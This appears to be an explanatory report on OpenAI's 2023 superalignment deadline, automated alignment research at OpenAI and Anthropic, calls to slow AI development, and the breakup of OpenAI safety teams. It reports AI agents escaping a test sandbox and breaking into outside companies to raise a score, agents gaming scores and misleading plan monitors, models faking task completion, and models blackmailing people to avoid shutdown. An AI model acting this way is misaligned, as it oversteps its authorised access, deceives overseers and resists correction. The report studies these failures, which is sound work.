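OpenAI set no penalty for missing its deadline, so the only consequence was embarrassment. In 2023, Miller demanded that OpenAI promise to abandon capabilities research if it failed. That promise would have added a serious penalty, but Mowshowitz had warned that it would tempt the company to declare success, which is a good reason to let someone else judge the result.

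The deadline probably affected the team most. A shared date helps 20 people decide which projects to drop. But the deadline did not give the executives who controlled OpenAI's chips enough reason to grant the team's requests for more.

### New dates, for a different goal

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman announced two more dates. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). He also called these goals the core thrust of the company's research program.

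By its own measurements, OpenAI met the first deadline. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had its automated research intern and was making strong progress toward the full researcher. *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman repeated the news at the company's developer conference later that month.

OpenAI chose this goal, defined it and judged the result itself, whereas in 2023 it had left the judging to other scientists. A follow-up by OpenAI in November measured how much its staff use AI agents, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run, and found that the agents' performance was still uneven. These are reasonable measures of how fast research is moving, but a company could improve on all of them without making its models any better aligned.

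The dates are therefore deadlines for capability, even though OpenAI says it is automating research partly because this could help solve alignment. If the company misses the 2027 goal, powerful systems may arrive before anyone knows how to align them, whereas missing the 2028 goal may delay those systems and give alignment researchers more time. Pressure to meet the 2028 goal could therefore make the 2027 goal harder to reach. OpenAI recognizes part of this problem, writing that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily justify rapid recursive self-improvement, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on democratic choices.

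Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, so that it could help solve the problem of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI now expects its automated researcher in March 2028, about nine months after that original deadline. Unless the system arrives early, OpenAI can't meet the 2027 goal the way it planned.

OpenAI could fairly reply that Leike had made the schedule depend on capable models. But he thought a delay would be acceptable because weak models would also make the problem less urgent, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, does not think the problem has become less urgent. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki published an essay calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination, with a section on pacing recursive self-improvement.

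### Did the dates lead to demands for caution?

At least one early demand for caution, Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, quoted the four-year goal at the start. In 2026 many more people called for caution, including people who build AI systems, but they gave other reasons.

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 by August 2. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow development if that ever became necessary,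 according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Willison reports two reasons for the signatories' concern: intense competition between companies and how fast AI advances once AI systems do some of the research. Neither depends on whether OpenAI keeps to a schedule for alignment. They also didn't need Altman's dates to know that automation was coming, since many could watch it happen at work.

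The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare. The breach probably did more to make it possible to discuss a slowdown at OpenAI than a research goal from 2023 did.

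OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. So OpenAI was working toward an automated researcher while asking for a way to slow such work down. Mowshowitz supported the letter because companies and governments will be unable to cooperate when they need to unless they prepare in advance.

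Sutskever also signed. He had helped set the 2027 deadline and now runs another company, Safe Superintelligence. His signature shows that he later wanted a way to slow AI down, but we can't tell whether his experience with the deadline had anything to do with it.

The alignment plans are indirectly connected to the alarm. The letter is about automated AI research, which OpenAI defends partly as a way to solve alignment. If that argument helped the company go ahead, the plan raised urgency by adding to the danger. People who defend the plans because they spur others to act can hardly count this as a benefit.

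### What would developers do with more time?

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing in September that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

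Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

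Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had little to do with the extra time. Studying the alignment risks of 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

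Leike and Sutskever were more hopeful about the models of 2023, writing in OpenAI's announcement that "we can use today's models to study many of these problems empirically". If Amodei is right, their four years began before there was much to study, and missing the deadline would be weaker evidence of how hard alignment is. If Leike and Sutskever were right, a pause in 2023 might have given researchers useful time after all. Both views are probably partly right. GPT-4 was too weak to do alignment research, but researchers could still use weak models to test some training methods.

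Amodei's argument also shows how a research plan can make a slowdown more attractive. People who expect future AI to solve alignment may see little point in waiting. Amodei wants people to run experiments now, so he has a use for the extra time. But the research he describes doesn't have to be automated, and he wants to slow down because of the danger, not because anyone missed a deadline.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning these ideas into law and set out five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, put them through tests and audits, and host outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would regulate how fast the most advanced models improve. By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a complete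 halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Embedded evaluators could have helped with OpenAI's 2023 goal by telling outsiders whether the team was on schedule. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Banks have to accept those supervisors, but Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators in, and only a law would make the arrangement binding.

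Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A limit on everyone's speed could help the leader stay ahead. This is a good argument for letting governments set the limit, though it doesn't make Amodei's reasons wrong.

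### How much time may be left?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made its own case for slowing down on November 10, 2026. It was responding to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

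Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

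| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much AI speeds up researchers, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

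Overtaking human researchers is a higher standard than OpenAI's goal for March 2028, which is an AI researcher that works under human supervision. Yet most of the estimates fall before that date. If the forecasters are right, Leike chose his mid-2027 deadline well. He wanted the team to have something to deliver even if AI progressed very fast, and the deadline falls in the middle of the year in which they expect AI to overtake human researchers.

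Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track to align" such a system. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A forecast of when the danger would arrive, made by people outside the companies, led to this demand for caution. OpenAI's promised date for a solution has had no comparable effect.

The forecast could easily change again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That is a different measure, but the change surprised them. Less than three months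 earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz adds that there are many skeptics. Both the pause and OpenAI's 2023 goal would require someone to decide when alignment was good enough. The pause would last until then, however long that took, while OpenAI's goal set a date for success but did not require anyone to stop if the research failed.

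## Has work on automated alignment made the lack of a solution easier to see?

Research can show that a problem is hard long before a missed deadline could alarm anyone. OpenAI admitted in July 2023 that it had no solution. Experiments could make that admission more specific by showing which methods fail and how badly.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a superhuman system, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. To see how well the large model could do without those mistakes,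 they trained another copy of it on the correct answers.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model it taught gets 75%, and the large model with a perfect teacher gets 90%. The student has then recovered half of the gap, a PGR of 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with a perfect teacher.

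The student could simply have copied its teacher's mistakes. Instead it nearly always did better than its teacher, but how much better depended on the task:

- On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even if they contradicted the teacher's.
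- On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but could recover over 40% when teacher and student were close in size.
- In predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The poor result on preferences matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on a model that makes this kind of prediction.

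Burns and colleagues also tested the idea of working up to superintelligence in small steps. They put two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student. This helped with chess, made little difference on the language tasks and did not help with predicting preferences.

OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) concluded that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" unless researchers improve it. OpenAI's public summary of the paper, which Leike co-wrote, said RLHF "could scale poorly". Five months earlier, Leike and Sutskever had written that current techniques "will not scale". The team could now measure the problem, but described it to the public less bluntly than before.

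The researchers also called their results "highly encouraging" because simple changes had helped so much. But they warned that the real problem might be harder than their test. The large models in the test had already learned from human writing how a competent person does these tasks, and a superhuman system may imitate people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The poor results are therefore more informative than the good ones, since a method that fails on the easier problem is unlikely to work on the harder one.

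### Nine agents on the same problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate this research. The team included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper. They gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a server that scored its answers. Each started with a vague idea from the researchers, such as changing how much weight to put on different training examples, and was otherwise left alone.

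In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chat answers people prefer. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. When the researchers didn't give the agents different starting ideas, the agents soon settled on similar approaches and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers.

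The agents' results don't establish that they solved the problem the Superalignment team found. OpenAI's students had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on a similar task in 2023, but the agents worked with much smaller models, and their methods didn't always carry over to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The next best scored 0.75 on math and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method and suspected that they had applied it poorly, so the test wasn't decisive.

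The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

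Wen and colleagues concluded that AI can already do useful alignment research when success has a clear score, and that the hard part now is designing scores that agents can't cheat. This is a more useful account of what is missing than saying alignment is unsolved, but it depends on people being able to tell when an agent has cheated. Anthropic warns that later models might produce an "alien science" whose ideas people can no longer check.

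### Ten failures with a score

In August, Anthropic published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten kinds of bad behavior that already had public benchmarks, including deception, privacy violations, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find ways to train each behavior out of a small model.

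Four agents first surveyed the research on each failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent had to write the paper first so that it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the results.

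The agents' score was the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results so that a method scored zero unless it improved every one. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions, and did not let agents copy the behavior of a stronger model.

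Anthropic reports in its summary that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every test with Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke a model into misbehaving. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

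Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

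The agents had an advantage in the comparison because they could see their results and try again, while the people submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so much of the difference between the averages came from weak human entries. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better.

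After each run, a monitoring system searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The rate includes only the cheating that the monitor could find, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

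One experiment closely resembled the plan to have each generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet, at 158 to 156 on an index that combines many tests. The scores also covered only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix.

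The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, although humans had chosen the benchmarks. The researchers later made their claims more cautious. They removed "Reliably" from the title, added "Well-characterized", and referred to "pre-specified benchmarks" instead of objective ones.

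### The work that people still did

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical and conceptual research, which Carlsmith also distinguishes, and direct work, which makes a particular system more aligned. It counts designing benchmarks as conceptual research, even though people usually do this as part of an experiment.

| Type of work | Who did it in the August study |
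|---|---|
| Empirical | Agents proposed and tested about 1,600 training methods |
| Direct | Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early Opus 4.8 |
| Conceptual | People chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and the rules |

The agents therefore automated much of the empirical research and some direct work, but people still did the conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt thinks developers who could automate conceptual research well would be "approximately done", because the same systems could work out how to automate the rest safely. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of whether a new idea is progress.

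This division also affects where extra effort is most useful. Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to speed up automated empirical research, because it needs nearly the same abilities as automated research on making AI more capable. But if automated empirical research arrives first, good measures of alignment become more valuable, because agents will optimize whatever measures people give them. With poor measures, a developer might get a worse system by optimizing for the score than by following its best guess about how to train one.

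### How a safety assessment could go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute explain what could happen if AI took over the conceptual work too. Their argument doesn't require any agent to sabotage the research. It starts from the premise that the research has to produce an accurate estimate of the chance that the next AI system is scheming.

Some of the work toward that estimate is crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether it is right, as with a mathematical proof. Other tasks are fuzzy, with no clear test of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for recognizing one. The dangerous tasks are those that people judge badly in consistent ways, because an agent trained on their ratings will learn their errors.

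Bowkis and colleagues give two examples. The first is judging how much substitute tests reveal about a powerful system. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because they can't safely give the real system a chance to cause a catastrophe. The second is combining many results into one estimate, which is difficult because studies often depend on the same assumptions.

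A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared assumptions can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, and researchers test it in ten studies. A safe system would pass them all, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, passing all ten reduces the chance that the system is scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming system would pass every study if that assumption were wrong. The chance of scheming is then about 9% after ten passes, and passing a thousand more studies based on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

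Scientists often make mistakes like this and later correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory persuaded them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover their mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

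People already make errors in alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make them harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and together they can produce far more work than people have time to read. Eventually, the solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

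AI models have already produced misleading work, although people caught these cases. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

AI and human researchers who look for a solution and don't find one can warn everyone else. But if nobody notices errors in their research, they will believe they have succeeded, and their documented results will give everyone else a reason to worry less.

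Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is, and they think further research could reduce the danger. For example, they suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers to see whether another team, with AI help, can find them. They were responding to proposals by Leike and others, so their work is also some evidence that plans for automated alignment can draw attention to the problem.

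### Unsolved, or starting to look solvable?

Two Anthropic researchers have views on the state of alignment that are closer than they sound. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Two months later, Leike gave *Alignment is not solved* the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable".

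Hubinger argues that good results so far are weak evidence about the hardest parts of the problem, because developers have hardly reached them. People can still read what a model has done and see whether it misbehaved. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, because their written reasoning showed their bad intentions. As of late 2025, Hubinger was still most worried about training AI systems to pursue real-world goals over long periods, as an AI chief executive would have to. Such training could reward a system for gathering resources and power, and for pretending to be aligned so that nobody changes its goals. In early 2024, Hubinger had put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%.

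A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that the evidence so far should count for more. Early theorists had expected advanced AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's models behave much more like people. This is a fair reason to worry less than those theorists did, but it doesn't address Hubinger's main point that developers had done little of the training most likely to produce ruthless behavior.

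Hubinger calls using AI for alignment research "a very good plan", but gives several reasons why people must keep working on the hard problems themselves. They may have to solve some of these problems to align the automated researcher. They also need to understand the research well enough to judge the AI's work, and if they wait to start, a race between companies might leave them too little time.

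Leike is encouraged by how easily Anthropic has corrected bad behavior. In the company's automated audits, each major Claude model released between May and November 2025 was more aligned than the one before. After some simple additions to the training, models almost stopped doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike thinks an automated alignment researcher is now in sight, and that human researchers will be able to check its work because alignment is their own field.

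Leike reports little progress on fuzzy tasks that are hard to judge, even though his team spent much of 2025 on them. He hopes automation can achieve a lot without them, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, and AI could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. One reader objected that if the same model repeats an experiment, it may repeat the same mistake. The reader also thought every long task involved fuzzy judgments, even in choosing which results to plot, so people could not check them separately. This is a serious problem for Leike's approach, although using several unrelated models might reduce it.

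Both researchers want to automate alignment research, and neither thinks anyone has solved the problem of overseeing superhuman systems. They disagree mainly about how much one can infer from success with current models about what comes next. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) holds that models are becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes, a view that fits both accounts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) rejects the question because people's values conflict and change, and treats AI safety as work that never ends.

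Encouraging news doesn't have to make people complacent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If that is right, effort now is worth more than if the problem were easy or hopeless.

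Outside reviewers have been less encouraged. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In METR's October review of the reasoning, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

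Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an early example of the kind of assessment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on several lines of evidence that include experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. It also concedes that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaved well only because it recognized the tests, several of those lines of evidence could be misleading for the same reason.

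METR's conclusion also depends on the models' abilities staying limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still considered the catastrophic risk from those models low. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each advance in automated research weakens the main reason for reassurance.

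There are also reasons to be careful with METR's findings. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, although they changed none of their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to oversee it. Because of those ties, METR's criticism of Anthropic is more credible than its reassurance. But the plans for automated alignment deserve little credit for the review, since Anthropic would need to assess the risks of its models even if it did not use them for alignment research.

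### Who can see the gap?

Specialists can see the lack of a solution most clearly. They know that a PGR of 0.97 on small models didn't carry over to production, and that humans chose the August benchmarks. But their conclusions also depend partly on their prior beliefs. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is "rather grim for everyone" if the problem is far beyond those methods.

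Executives at AI companies have easy access to the research, but it may encourage them. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, covered the April experiment under the words "automated research beats humans". The Decoder's headline was about how the results vanished in production. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the first would think the problem was much closer to a solution than someone who read only the second. Amodei did not include the limits of these experiments among his main reasons for slowing down.

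The public has mostly heard about the speed of AI development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Speed is easier to explain than fuzzy tasks or correlated errors, and it can worry people who know nothing about alignment research.

Hubinger wants researchers to create small, deliberately misaligned models, partly because these could convince the rest of the world that the hard problems are real. But people may find a real incident more convincing than a laboratory demonstration, and a legislator needs no technical training to see what was wrong with the reasoning of one of OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face break-in. The agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue",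 in a passage Großmann quotes.

The research results are harder to use in a hearing than a broken promise, because a poor score at predicting preferences needs a long explanation. When five senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, seven months after the weak-to-strong paper, their first question was about the 20% of compute it had promised. The good results need less explanation, but a legislator who hears that AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and doesn't know that this refers to a few benchmarks and a small model, could reasonably conclude that the problem is almost solved.

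## What did the closing of the safety teams do to the argument?

People who can't follow alignment research can still understand that a company has closed a team it had called vital. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, ten months into a four-year program, and has since broken up at least two other teams that dealt with advanced AI. The closings seem to weaken the claim that the 2023 plan made people take the danger seriously, unless the closing itself alarmed people.

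### May 2024

Sutskever resigned first and wrote politely that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Leike left the same week and was much less polite. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he wrote of a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute.

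OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, which Kahn summarized as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

This has some support in Amodei's later argument that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, which is a reason to study the newest models available. But Superalignment was already running experiments. In its weak-to-strong paper, it used existing models to study a problem that developers will face only later. Tests of the next product can show whether it is safe to release, but not whether human oversight will still work in a few years.

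### The teams that closed later

Neither of the next two teams was trying to automate alignment research. AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. In a farewell post quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and said that being on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI had offered to support his work.

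Some of his team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new group under Joshua Achiam that lasted about 16 months. OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and described the new job in the same terms as the old team's purpose (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Achiam had also left by August, along with the head of safety systems and the head of ethics.

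That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. Brockman called the change a "deeper integration" of safety with model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

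| Team | Closed | Purpose | What happened to the staff or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Align superintelligence, using automated researchers | About 25 people moved to other groups |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advise on readiness for AGI | Divided among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission | Seven people moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026 (OpenAI denies it) | Assess catastrophic risks from models | Divided by subject among existing teams |

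### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

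OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that after the three published a letter on October 8, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a different account of each case:

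- Korbak tried to follow rules for the Hugging Face investigation that OpenAI was still writing. He said separately that the company told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says senior people knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
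- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, the other outside group in the investigation. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

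Both accounts could be partly true. If OpenAI was making up the rules as it went, someone could have broken one in good faith. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by naming the rules and the violations, but it didn't in its public statements.

None of the three ran an automated alignment program. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping it possible to follow a model's written reasoning, which is one of the few ways to check whether an automated researcher is being honest. Any developer that wants to rely on automated researchers would need this work.

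### Was the concern ever real?

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that OpenAI probably cared about safety and then gave it up for profit. Salib, a law professor, was writing five days after Superalignment closed. Some people take the closings as proof that OpenAI never believed its own warning, but Salib found it hard to believe that the company had been "just kidding all along". Companies don't normally market a product by telling customers it might kill everyone they know, and cigarette and opioid companies hid the dangers of their products.

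He also argued that the people who left were sincere. Leike and Sutskever could have found equally prestigious work making AI more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI's governance team, put his shares at risk by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, which people don't usually do for a publicity campaign.

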